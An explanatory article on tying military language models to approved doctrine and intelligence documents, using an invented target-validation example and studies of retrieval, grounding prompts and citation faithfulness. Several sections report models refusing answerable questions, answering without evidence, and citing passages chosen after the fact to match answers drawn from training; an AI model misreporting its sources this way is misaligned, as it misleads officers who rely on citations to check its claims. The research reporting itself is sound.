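# Restricting Military Language Models to Approved Doctrine and Intelligence Documents

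## How a model is tied to an approved document collection

A large language model writes text one word or part of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. In training, software adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numerical values, until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Much of the information in that text can later appear in the model's answers, even when it has no document to consult. Researchers call this trained-in information parametric knowledge. Users cannot see where a statement based on it came from, and the training text stops at some date. Models also hallucinate, which means they produce false statements, or false claims that a source supports a statement, in the same assured tone as true ones.

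Armed forces have large collections of vetted documents and want a model's answers to come from them. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Patrick Lewis and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory named in 2020. Software searches the approved collection for passages relevant to the user's question, and the model writes its answer from those passages.

### Doctrine and intelligence holdings

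Two kinds of document make up most of such a collection, and "approved" means something different for each.

Doctrine is the set of principles by which a force plans and fights. The US Department of Defense's dictionary calls it "authoritative but requires judgment in application". In the US Army, much of it comes from the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Task & Purpose reported that the directorate's manuals end up defining almost every aspect of Army life. Writing doctrine has traditionally taken years, according to the U.S. Army's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*, though writers now use AI tools to shorten the work. The schools and units concerned review drafts, and a senior officer approves the final text. That approval settles how the Army wants a thing done, so the manual is doctrine even if a tactic in it later turns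 out to be poor. Regulations and technical manuals work in much the same way.

Intelligence holdings are reports about the world, such as who occupies a building or where a unit was on Tuesday. Collectors, analysts and reviewers vet them as evidence. Under the grading scheme that NATO forces use, a letter from A to F rates the reliability of the source and a digit from 1 to 6 rates the credibility of the information. A B2 report comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. An analyst may properly release a doubtful report as long as the grade goes with it, so a report's presence in the holdings means that someone thought it worth reading, not that anyone found it to be true.

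A doctrine manual goes out of date on a known day, when its replacement is published, but an intelligence report can go out of date without anyone on the reporting side noticing, for example when the enemy leaves the building it describes.

### Why a commander or a designer wants bounded answers

A commander is accountable for the orders they sign. If an investigator asks why the staff believed a building was a headquarters, the staff need a dated and graded report to point to, because "the model produced it" is no use as an answer. Military terms can also differ from civilian usage. In US Army doctrine, to *seize* a bridge is to take possession of it by force, and to *secure* it is to keep the enemy from damaging or destroying it. A model that uses the civilian sense of "secure" can put the wrong task into a draft order, and a tired staff officer may well miss the error.

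Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in US weapon systems, requires rigorous verification and realistic testing. A test team can't test a component against everything on the internet, but it can work through a fixed collection of documents with version numbers before the system reaches a unit.

Both assume that limiting a model's documents limits the statements in its output. How far this holds depends on how the restriction works, which is easier to follow in a small example.

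### Four documents and one question

Suppose a brigade's approved collection contains thousands of files, among them these four. All are invented.

| Document | Content | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| *Target Validation*, 2025 edition | Staff must confirm a building's use from a report no more than 14 days old | Current |
| *Target Validation*, 2019 edition | The same sentence, with 90 days in place of 14 | Superseded, but still in the collection |
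| Intelligence report, 14 January 2026 | Building 14 is an enemy battalion headquarters | Grade B2 |
| Intelligence report, 20 March 2026 | Building 14 is a clinic | Grade C3: fairly reliable source, possibly true |

On 24 March 2026 a staff officer types, "Is Building 14 an enemy headquarters, and is our reporting recent enough to act on?" The January report is 69 days old and the March report is four days old. The March report has the weaker grade, but only it meets the current age limit, and international humanitarian law protects medical facilities from attack. A competent officer with all four documents would hold off and ask for fresh reporting.

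### From question to cited answer

Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, describes the now common way to prepare a document collection before anyone asks a question. Software extracts the text from the original files and splits it into passages, often a few paragraphs long. An embedding model, a separate neural network, turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. A database stores the vectors alongside the passages.

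Splitting a document into passages can lose information. In the example, the 14-day rule might be on page 41 of the manual and the words "2025 edition" on the cover. After the split, the passage with the rule has no date unless the software copies the title, edition and date into the record of every passage. The grade at the head of an intelligence report is lost in the same way unless it is copied too. Builders call this record metadata. In the index, the two editions of *Target Validation* differ only in their metadata and one number.

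When the officer's question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector as well. The retriever, the component that selects passages, then compares the question's vector **q** with each passage's vector **p**. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{p}) = \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert}$$

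A score near 1 means the question and passage vectors point in almost the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The retriever ranks the passages by this score and keeps the top few. For example, if it keeps three and the scores are 0.84 for the January report, 0.79 for the March report, 0.74 for the 2025 manual and 0.73 for the 2019 manual, it leaves out the 2019 manual. Many systems also run a keyword search, which is good at finding exact strings such as "Building 14", and filter out anything the user isn't cleared to read.

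The language model has not been used so far. Weber writes that in this narrow form of RAG, the model only formulates an answer from the material it is given.

Next, the software assembles a prompt, a single long text that contains a standing instruction, the three passages with their titles and dates, and the officer's question. The instruction might read: "Answer only from the numbered passages and cite them. If they do not contain the answer, say so." This is a request in ordinary language, and it does not change the model's weights or remove anything stored in them.

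The model then writes its answer. Here it should write that the reports conflict, that the January report identified a headquarters and the March report a clinic, and that only the March report meets the 14-day limit, with a citation after each statement. In many systems the model generates the citation marks the same way it generates every other word, and the interface turns them into links. In others, separate software matches the finished sentences to passages and adds the citations. Either way, the officer can open the cited passages and compare them with the answer.

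That run went well only because the 2025 edition of the manual scored 0.01 higher than the 2019 edition. If the officer had worded the question differently, the 2019 edition might have replaced it. If the March report had also dropped out of the top three, the same system could have answered fluently that Building 14 is a headquarters and that the report it relied on, at 69 days old, was within the 90-day limit, and every statement in that answer would have matched a document in the approved collection.

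Weber distinguishes this fixed sequence from agentic RAG, where the model itself decides what to look for. It runs a search, reads the results and may search again, using whatever tools the builder has connected, such as enterprise search, database queries or web search. Such a model could detect that the January report is old and search for a newer one. But the boundary of the collection now depends on which tools are connected, and if they include web search, answers can come from anywhere on the web.

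### Putting doctrine into the weights

Engineers can also give a finished model doctrine by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a chosen set of texts, in this case manuals or past staff work. For each position in the text, the software computes the probability the model gave to the actual next word and adjusts the model's weights to raise it. After enough passes, the model writes in the style of the manuals, uses their abbreviations and can often reproduce their content without looking anything up.

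People outside the field often call both methods "training", and the difference gets lost. Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026) described the model behind an Army chatbot as "trained on internal information" from the conflicts in Ukraine and Iran. The Army's own accounts of the same system, VICTOR, speak of connecting existing repositories and taking databases in, which fits retrieval much better. (They do not rule out some fine-tuning on top.)

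The difference between retrieval and fine-tuning matters a great deal to a force that wants bounded answers. If engineers had fine-tuned a model on both editions of *Target Validation*, its weights would hold traces of both the 14-day and the 90-day rule. Which rule the model gave might depend on the wording of the question or on how often each edition appeared in the training text. The model would also have no passage to cite, since weights contain no record of which document changed them. Engineers can withdraw the 2019 edition from a retrieval system by deleting the file and its index entries, but to remove it from weights they would, in practice, have to go back to an earlier copy of the model and repeat the fine-tuning without it.

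A retriever can skip a secret report when the user is not cleared to read it, but a model fine-tuned on that report retains that information in every conversation. Fine-tuning also leaves nearly all of the earlier training in place, so it adds doctrine without restricting the model to it.

Fine-tuning can make a model better at reading military shorthand or laying out an order in the right format, and engineers can combine it with retrieval, using fine-tuning for style and retrieval for facts. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them at institutions under the Chinese People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early version of Meta's openly available Llama model into a tool they called ChatBIT. They fine-tuned it for military dialogue and question answering on about 100,000 military dialogue records. ChatBIT was a research model, and it is not publicly known whether any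 Chinese unit uses it.

### Systems in use

The clearest public case of a military chatbot tied to the service's own documents is the US Army's VICTOR, which the Combined Arms Command at Fort Leavenworth manages. It addresses a familiar problem, which is that soldiers give up looking for lessons and manuals scattered across systems that do not connect. In the U.S. Army's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026), Lt. Col. Jonathan Nielsen, who leads the project, said the aim was to join AI with the "massive canon of knowledge we have in our doctrine library" and with soldiers' experience. A first group of soldiers and Army civilians received the application in August 2026, and the team was aiming to launch it to the whole force in the fall.

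Later that month, Paul Reese of the Combined Arms Center told a conference in Augusta, Georgia, that VICTOR was still in its prototyping phase and that the Army was only that week starting to load its databases, of which it had identified more than 1,600. According to AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026), these hold after-action reviews, professional papers and course programs as well as doctrine. Reese said the release was intended to start in October. No public announcement of a wider launch had appeared by early December 2026.

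Under the plan Reese described, each soldier would have a profile, and VICTOR would tailor tactics to the theater where that soldier is serving. A soldier transferred to Alaska would see different material from one posted to the jungle, so two soldiers who asked the same question could get answers from different documents. VICTOR would also show where a large share of the force departs from doctrine, which might lead the Army to change the doctrine.

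What "approved" can mean depends on the mix of sources in the collection. Relaying a report in *WIRED*, IBTimes UK described a chatbot, VictorBot, that also writes answers from soldiers' forum posts and cites the threads. A sergeant's post about a jammed antenna may be more useful and more current than the manual, but no doctrine directorate has reviewed it, and a citation to it looks much like a citation to a field manual. In the same account, Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said the system reduces the risk of error by grounding every response in verifiable Army records. Anyone with access can open a forum post and verify what the soldier wrote, but that does not establish that the soldier was right.

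The Army's AIAM maintenance program is a narrower tool that comes closer to the closed collection in the example. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs* that the Army was piloting it in October 2026. Soldiers query it for repair references, and when they record a fault, a supervisor vets the entry. The subject is small, and the manuals were written to answer the questions mechanics ask.

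Most military use of language models is not tied to an approved document collection. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, opened in December 2025 and offers commercial models for back-office work and other tasks, starting with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil joined on 31 August 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*), and xAI's Grok was added around the same time. The platform is open to 3 million people (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). In September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of them had used it and that about half a million did so nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Graham (2026) gives a higher figure from the same week in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million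 users in one week*. By either count, GenAI.mil had reached more than half of the workforce while VICTOR was still with its first test group.

ChatGPT Mil is accredited for sensitive but unclassified information at Impact Level 5, a Defense Department cloud-security standard. The standard covers the protection of what users type in, not where the answers come from, and a general model will answer a question about doctrine from trained-in knowledge unless the user supplies the manual. Harper noted that personnel had built some 100,000 agents on the platform by the spring of 2026. Some of these may search a fixed set of files, but the total doesn't show how many. Mazol added that the department intends to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, which would place general-purpose models alongside the intelligence holdings.

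When a tool does search a closed collection, its makers tend to present that restriction as the reason to trust it. Miller's remark about verifiable Army records is one example. The legal publisher LexisNexis has promised that its research assistant for lawyers draws on a "closed universe of authoritative content", but independent testers have since found false statements in a good number of its answers.

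## What the restriction limits and what it leaves open

LexisNexis's "closed universe" describes what the software searches. What the model then writes is a separate matter, and the standard formula for retrieval keeps the two apart. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, treated the retrieved document as an unknown and summed over the possibilities, as *REALM* (2020) had done a few months earlier. With *D* standing for a set of retrieved passages:

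$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})=\sum_{D}p(D\mid\text{question})\times p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question},D)$$

The retriever's factor, p(*D* | question), is the probability that the search returns the set *D* for this question. The model's factor, p(answer | question, *D*), is the probability that the language model writes this answer when its prompt contains the question and *D*. Most working systems join the top passages into a single prompt, which *BERAG* (2026) calls concatenative RAG. One set then has probability 1 and all the others have probability 0, so these systems need only one term of the sum. In the Building 14 example, that set was the two intelligence reports and the 2025 manual.

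An approved collection changes only the retriever's factor. It gives zero probability to any set of passages that includes one from outside the collection, so a blog post or a foreign newspaper can't reach the prompt. The guarantee is firm because ordinary search software enforces it, whatever the model does.

The model's factor has no such limit. At each step of writing, the model gives some probability to every piece of text in its vocabulary. The passages in the prompt shift those probabilities, often enormously, but they remove nothing from the vocabulary. After reading the two reports, the model is very unlikely to write that Building 14 is a school, but it can. (Many systems discard the least likely pieces at each step. They discard by likelihood, though, and not by source.)

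Lewis and colleagues found that their system could answer from knowledge learned in training, and they counted this as a strength. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, the system answered correctly 11.8 percent of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that could only copy answers from passages would have scored zero on those questions. They also tracked how much each document influenced the model as it wrote a sentence about Ernest Hemingway. A passage mentioning *The Sun Also Rises* had a strong influence as the model wrote "Sun", but less afterward, because the model could complete the title from its weights. A model can therefore start a sentence from a document and finish it from trained-in knowledge without showing the reader where it switched.

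Builders can restrict a system in four places. They can limit what it reads, as an approved collection does. They can also instruct the model to use only the documents, train it to follow its context, or limit the output so that the interface shows only text copied from the passages. Instructions and training act on the model's probabilities, and only make some answers less likely. Ordinary software can enforce a copying rule, which gives any sentence not copied from the passages a probability of zero.

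### Telling the model to use only the documents

The grounding instruction is easy to add, and nearly every system has one. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) measured how strongly it affects models' answers. The study used facts from Wikidata, a public database, in place of prose documents. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". Canedo put 125 questions to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 16 experiments with 30,841 trials. The study scored answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the answer's words that are right with the share of the right answer's words that the answer includes.

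In the most relevant experiment, the prompt contained no facts, only a line stating that none were available. Models told to answer "using only the provided facts" scored 0.035, and a reworded strict instruction lowered the score to 0.019. When a different prompt let them answer from knowledge learned in training, they scored 0.299 on the same questions. Because no prompt supplied any facts, the difference came from the instruction, which can suppress most of the correct answers a model would otherwise give.

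Canedo warns that this figure does not describe a working pipeline, because the experimenter created the empty prompts, while a deployed retriever normally returns some passages. It would be more useful for a builder to know how many correct answers the instruction loses when the right passages are present. Canedo ran that comparison but could not get a usable number from it. The strict prompt required a fixed layout with a line beginning "Answer:", while the looser prompt let the models reply in free prose, which the scoring software read less reliably. With a fallback routine for reading prose switched on, the strict instruction appeared to lower the score by 0.045. With the routine off, the same trials showed a gain of 0.039. Both results were statistically significant.

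The comparison between 0.035 and 0.299 has a similar but smaller flaw, because the two prompts differed in more than the restriction. F1 also gives both refusals and wrong answers a score of zero. Canedo attributes the low strict scores to models declining to answer, but 0.035 doesn't measure how often they wrote something unsupported.

Another of Canedo's experiments, closer to a real failure, paired each question with facts that belonged to a different question. Under the strict prompt, the score fell from 0.579 to 0.005. Under a prompt that invited the models to add their own knowledge, it fell from 0.627 to 0.231, and nearly all of the remaining score came from knowledge learned in training. The models scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without help and 0.006 on the rest. Doctrine questions would resemble the first group and intelligence questions the second. Many US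 Army manuals are public, so a model may well have learned an old edition in training and give a plausible answer without any passage. Building 14 appears in no model's training data, so whatever a model writes about it without a report is a guess.

Models do worse when the prompt contains a passage that nearly answers the question. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built pairs of contexts for the same question. One context held the evidence, and the other was almost identical but lacked the key fact. They told 39 models with downloadable weights to answer only from the context and otherwise to reply "I don't know". The best model answered when the evidence was present and declined when it was missing for about 75 percent of the pairs.

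Most of the errors were answers given without evidence, which clearly outnumbered needless refusals in 35 of the 39 models. The 31-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 answered 23 percent of the questions whose context lacked the key fact. A small Olmo 3 model had the lowest rate, 12 percent, but it also refused 48 percent of the questions it had the evidence to answer. Every model sometimes gave the correct answer when the context did not contain it, which suggests it was using knowledge from its training. Within most model families, the larger models did this more often.

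Canedo's models followed the instruction almost completely, while those of Zhang and colleagues often did not. Some of the gap may come from the models, since Canedo used commercial ones. But the tasks also differed in a way that matters for an approved collection. Declining is more obviously the right response when the prompt contains no facts. A brigade's collection of thousands of files will nearly always yield something close to the question, such as a report on Building 41 or last year's version of the rule, so the model has to detect that the decisive fact is missing.

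*MisleadQA* (2026) tested the effect of a firmer instruction by running six models on 959 questions, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that told them to stay faithful to the context. When the passage gave no sound basis for an answer, the models abstained 78 percent of the time with the firmer prompt, up from 12 percent. They answered the remaining 22 percent anyway, and about a third of those answers were correct even though the passage did not support them. But when the passage did support the right answer, the models gave it 91 percent of the time, down from 99 percent. The new prompt changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which part of the wording caused these effects.

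Shrinking a system's collection to make it safer can increase its unsupported answers, because the model more often has to decline to answer, which it does badly. If 10 percent of staff questions have no adequate passage and the model answers 23 percent of those anyway, which is Gemma 4's rate, the system gives an unsupported answer to 2.3 percent of all questions. If security officers remove files until 30 percent of questions have no adequate passage, the figure rises to 6.9 percent. The shares of 10 and 30 percent are invented, and the contexts in the test were deliberately hard, but the figure still rises as long as the model's rate stays the same.

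Longer reasoning does not reliably help either. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025), a study of six models, found that asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reduce their reliance on trained-in knowledge. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, switching on the reasoning mode of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 raised its rate of answers without evidence from 28 to 57 percent, though one smaller Qwen model improved.

### Training the model to stay with its documents

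A builder can also train the model to answer only when the context contains the evidence it needs. Zhang and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring behavior more likely. When the evidence was missing, the model gained a point for abstaining and lost one for answering. When it was present, the model gained a point for a correct answer and lost one for abstaining.

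Training on matched pairs of contexts worked fairly well. On questions that required several facts, the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had answered 57 percent of the time without evidence, and this fell to 18 percent. Needless refusals rose from 6.5 to 10.6 percent. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the answerable examples from one dataset and the unanswerable ones from another, the model learned to tell the datasets apart. It refused one kind of question 96 percent of the time even when it had the evidence, and answered the other kind 83 percent of the time when it had none. A military developer could easily make the same mistake by taking answerable examples from manuals and unanswerable ones from intelligence reports. The resulting model might answer any question that resembles the manual examples, even without evidence.

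Fine-tuning on the wrong examples can also make a model rely less on the documents it is given. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), fine-tuning on questions whose answers are already in a model's weights makes it rely more on the weights. Examples in which the document contradicts the weights make it rely more on the document, though a model that always follows the document will also repeat the document's errors. A force that fine-tunes on its best-known public manuals may therefore be teaching the model to ignore the passages it retrieves.

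### How a claim gets past the collection

Trained-in knowledge is only one source of statements that no approved document supports. In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much it contributes. They split medical and general questions into small sub-questions and ran three older models with evidence only, with evidence plus the model's own knowledge, and with no documents. In 28 percent of the medical sub-questions and 42 percent of the general ones, the evidence-only run failed and at least one of the other runs succeeded. Elchafei and colleagues take this to mean that the model overrode relevant evidence. The results are weak support for that reading, because the same pattern would appear if the passages were on topic but incomplete. On the medical questions, all three models scored higher when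 they could mix evidence with their own knowledge, which shows why builders feel pressure to loosen the restriction.

In an unsound inference, the model starts from a real passage but draws a conclusion the passage doesn't support. A model might write, "The March report is four days old, so the reporting is sufficient to act on." Under the 2025 manual's 14-day rule, a recent report is necessary, but the model treats it as sufficient. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-examined a widely used set of model answers and found 1.68 times as many cases of hallucination as the original annotators had marked, which suggests that human checkers easily miss unsupported statements.

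A model can also join two passages that do not belong together. From the two reports on Building 14, it could write, "A B2 report of 20 March identifies Building 14 as a battalion headquarters." The grade and the headquarters come from the January report, and the date comes from the March one. Every part of the sentence is in the collection, but the sentence is false and could get a clinic bombed. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such mergers amalgamated hallucinations. A builder can't solve this by forbidding the model to combine passages, because good answers also combine them. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a customer asks about a free trial. The correct statement that verified new users can get one seven-day extension draws on three separate sentences in the company's policy.

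The last route starts with the user. Suppose the officer asks, "Why did the 2025 edition drop the requirement for two independent sources?" when neither edition had such a requirement. The retriever will still return both editions, since they are the closest match, and the model may give reasons for a change that never happened. Nobody vetted the question, but it is in the same prompt as the approved passages and influences both factors of the formula. Earlier studies that *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) reviews found that models have difficulty spotting a false premise and agree with it more often when the user states it more firmly.

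One remedy is to have a model list the assumptions in each question and mark each as true or false before answering. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) describes the risk that this makes answers to ordinary questions worse when the checking is weak. On a staff, senior people are the most likely to state a premise firmly.

### Four meanings of "bounded"

When a vendor or a program office calls a system's answers bounded by approved sources, the phrase can mean any of four things.

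| What "bounded" can mean | How it could fail for Building 14 |
|---|---|
| The cited source exists | The answer cites a 2024 edition of *Target Validation*, which nobody published |
| The source supports the claim | The answer states that the clinic opened in March and cites the March report, which records only that the building is a clinic |
| The claim is true and in force | The answer allows reports up to 90 days old and correctly cites the 2019 edition |
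| The model used the source | The model writes "14 days" from its weights, then cites the 2025 edition because the number matches |

Software can guarantee that a cited source exists by rejecting any citation that does not match a document in the collection. Whether the source supports the claim depends on the model, so someone has to read the passage or run a check on it. Whether the claim is true depends on the documents. *Lost-in-the-Later* distinguishes support from truth, since a model can faithfully follow an inaccurate context and can also be right without using the context. Approval helps ensure that a claim is true when the source is a current manual, but much less when it is an intelligence report.

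It is hardest to tell whether the model used the source it cites. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. For example, a model asked for Germany's capital may take "The capital of Germany is Berlin" from a document and repeat it with a citation. It may also produce "Berlin" from its weights and then cite the same document because it matches. The reader sees the same answer in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call the second behavior post-rationalization, and in their experiment it affected up to 57 percent of citations.

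Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with tighter controls on a smaller open model. They took four words from the model's own answer, pasted them into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, and asked the question again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still among the retrieved passages. Roughly one citation in seven moved to the altered passage on two sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, compared with 9 percent on a third set and 3 percent on a set built from other web pages. Three versions of the model that were trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better.

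The test shows that the model sometimes picks its citations by matching words. The test does not directly show which text produced the answer, so the true share of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower.

Whether a system takes a claim from the cited passage or from its weights matters most when the documents change. It matters little for a single answer if the passage supports the claim. Suppose the Army replaces the 14-day rule with a 7-day rule and updates the collection. A system that took the number from the passage will change its answer, but one that took it from its weights may keep writing "14 days" and cite the new manual. The earlier tests, which it passed, would not have revealed this problem.

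### Copying source text only

One way to stop a model from inventing text is to let it only quote its sources. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for research papers and describes the approach as "hallucination-free". A model marks the stretches of text that answer the question, and the user sees them word for word. The model can't invent sentences or add facts from its training, and every name and number appears as it does in the source.

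A system that can only copy text from its sources can still select text that does not answer the question. Recski and colleagues tested this selection step on 100 pairs of a query and a retrieved passage, of which 53 were irrelevant. Their best model scored an F1 of 0.54 against the words the researchers had marked as relevant. About 65 percent of the words it selected were ones they had marked, and it found about 45 percent of all the words they had marked. For a query about the number of downsampled training examples in hate speech detection, several of the other models copied text from a passage that did not mention downsampling. The benchmark is small, and the researchers noted that relevance was often hard to judge.

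Copied sentences can mislead when they are taken out of context. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, asked people to check 1,600 news summaries that 16 systems had made purely by copying. The readers found at least one of five problems in 30 percent of them. One summary of an article about Mount Everest placed the fragment "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash". In the article, the climbers died trying to reach the summit. Only about 5 percent of the summaries contained false connections like this. More often, a copied sentence began with "but" or "he" and the text that explained it was missing. These were older systems summarizing news, so the rate may not carry over to staff work, but a rule without its exception or a report without its date would mislead in the same way.

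For Building 14, a copying system could return one line, "Building 14 is an enemy battalion headquarters", exactly as the January report has it. The officer asked about today, and by answering with that line the system asserts that it still applies. The quotation is perfect and the answer is wrong. (Whether quoted text supports the statement beside it is something that researchers have tested on medical tools.)

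A system that can only copy also cannot write some of the sentences an officer most needs. On 24 March the January report is 69 days old, but no document in the collection contains that number, because it has to be calculated from two dates. No document states that the two reports conflict, either. The system would have to show the officer both reports and the rule, and leave the comparison to the officer. Some commanders would prefer that for a decision about a possible clinic.

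## Finding the right passage, and what happens when it is missing

A system can show the officer both reports on Building 14 only if the retriever finds both. Retrievers match words or meanings, or let a language model run its own searches, and many systems combine these methods.

### Matching words and matching meanings

Keyword search is the oldest of them. Its usual scoring formula, BM25, adds up points for every word of the question that a passage contains:

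$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\ln\left(\frac{N+1}{n_t+0.5}\right)\times\frac{f_t\,(k+1)}{f_t+k\,(1-b+b\,L/\bar{L})}$$

Here *N* is the number of passages in the collection and *n*ₜ is the number that contain the word *t*, so the first factor is large for rare words. The second factor grows with *f*ₜ, the number of times the word appears in the passage, but it levels off, so further repetition adds little to the score. It also discounts passages whose length *L* is above average, since long passages contain more words by chance. The builder sets *k* and *b*, often to 1.2 and 0.75.

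Suppose the brigade's collection has 10,000 passages, of which 1,000 contain "building", 200 contain "14", 2,000 contain "enemy", 500 contain "headquarters" and 3,000 contain "report". The first factor then gives these words 2.30, 3.91, 1.61, 2.99 and 1.20 points. If no word occurs twice in a passage and every passage has average length, the second factor is 1 and the score is the sum of the points for the matching words. The January report matches "building", "14", "enemy" and "headquarters" in the officer's question, so it scores 10.81.

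The last column of this table averages the keyword and vector scores after rescaling each set so that the best passage gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The vector scores come from the earlier example.

| Passage | Keyword score | Vector score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| January report (headquarters) | 10.81 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| March report (clinic) | 6.21 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| *Target Validation*, 2025 | 7.41 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
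| *Target Validation*, 2019 | 3.50 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

The current manual now scores much higher than the superseded one, but only because the "14" in "14 days" happens to match the "14" in "Building 14". If the officer had asked about Building 90, the 2019 edition's 90-day rule would have raised its score in the same way. The March report scores lower because it contains neither "enemy" nor "headquarters", so an officer who asks whether a building is a headquarters is more likely to see reports that describe it as one.

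Vector search can match "clinic" with "medical facility", which share no words, but it may give almost the same vector to Building 14 and Building 41.

Many systems add a reranker, a model that reads the question and one passage together and scores the pair. It is slower than comparing stored vectors, so it usually runs only on the best few dozen passages. Mahawar, Bhalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Air Force Policy and Logistics Compliance*, tested one on 17 questions about a single Air Force manual. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which gives each question a score of 1 if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on, then averages the scores. Vector search scored 0.418 alone and 0.528 with the reranker. With 17 questions, the size of the gain is only a rough estimate.

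### Letting the model run the search

In an agentic system, the language model writes the search queries. For Building 14, it might first search for "Building 14" and receive two reports that disagree. It could then search for the age limit on reports, receive both editions of *Target Validation*, and search once more for the current edition. This lets the model word each query for one thing, instead of having to find both the reports and the rule with a single query.

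The model also has to decide when to stop searching. If it stops after the first query, its answer will lack the age limit. It might also not search at all. *Didact* (Bodhankar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for searching Australian Defence documents whose first step decides whether a question needs a search or the model can answer it directly. A direct answer can draw only on the conversation so far and what the model learned in training, so a builder who wants answers limited to approved documents has to make the search compulsory.

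### Why military text is hard to search

General-purpose models learn what words mean mostly from civilian text. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, Ruiz and Sell (2024) asked two models how to keep an advancing brigade supplied with Class III and Class V, the US Army's terms for fuel and ammunition. The general model, Zephyr, explained them as "consumables" and "repair parts". An embedding model that misunderstood the terms in the same way could match a question about ammunition with passages about spare parts.

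*EngineTalk*, by Maas, Smit and Linden, describes an assistant for Royal Netherlands Navy crews who maintain diesel engines. The team combined vector search with keyword search, partly because they expected embedding models to handle specialist terms and Dutch text poorly. The crews ask questions in Dutch, and the manuals are in Dutch and English. In early tests, the vector search strongly favored passages in the language of the question, even when there were better ones in the other language. The team therefore translated each question, generated several rewordings in both languages, searched with all of them and favored passages that several searches returned. A coalition headquarters would face the same problem with more languages.

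Near-identical editions of a manual also cause mistakes in practice. DefenseScoop reported that an Army AI tool used an outdated manual while writers were preparing a doctrine test, and that they caught the error only because the person using the tool was an expert on the subject.

Tables and maps can lose information when software extracts their text. A table can become a string of words and numbers, and if the document is split into passages just below the header row, a passage might read "Class V 3 7 15" with nothing to show what the numbers count. The software may recover a map's place names but not their positions. A text search then can't find which buildings are within 500 meters of a clinic, although anyone could see this on the map.

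Security labels hide some documents from some users by design. Didact keeps a separate index for each access level, and the user's access key selects the index before the search starts. Bodhankar and colleagues assigned the levels to public documents at random to demonstrate the mechanism. Other systems search everything and then remove what the user may not read. If such a system keeps the top three passages and the user is cleared for only one, the model gets just that one, even if the fourth and fifth were relevant and open to that user.

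Suppose the March report on Building 14 is classified above the officer's clearance. The retriever correctly skips it. The model receives the January report, with no sign that a newer one exists, and answers that the building was a headquarters 69 days ago. The system often can't warn the officer, because the existence of the March report may itself be secret. It can still print the same notice under every answer, naming the highest classification level it searched, since a fixed notice reveals nothing about any one report.

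The labels are also often wrong. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported that the Pentagon would test automated classification within six months. In an August request to industry for such a system, officials described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that over-classified information may not reach the organizations that need it, including coalition partners. A retriever that enforces labels will withhold a useful report if its label is too restrictive, and it can't find pages that exist only on paper.

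### What tests on defense text measure

The best-known defense benchmarks test what models can state without documents. The Army's MilBench, which Ruiz and Sell introduced in 2024, consists of multiple-choice tasks. On 577 questions from Army courses and exams, an Army model fine-tuned on unclassified Army publications scored 69.9 percent, while Llama 3 8B, a general model of similar size, scored 72.9 percent. The Army model did better on average across the whole set of tasks. (The US Army War College uses the same name for an unrelated pilot, in which it puts commercial models through its oral examination. No faculty member failed any of them.)

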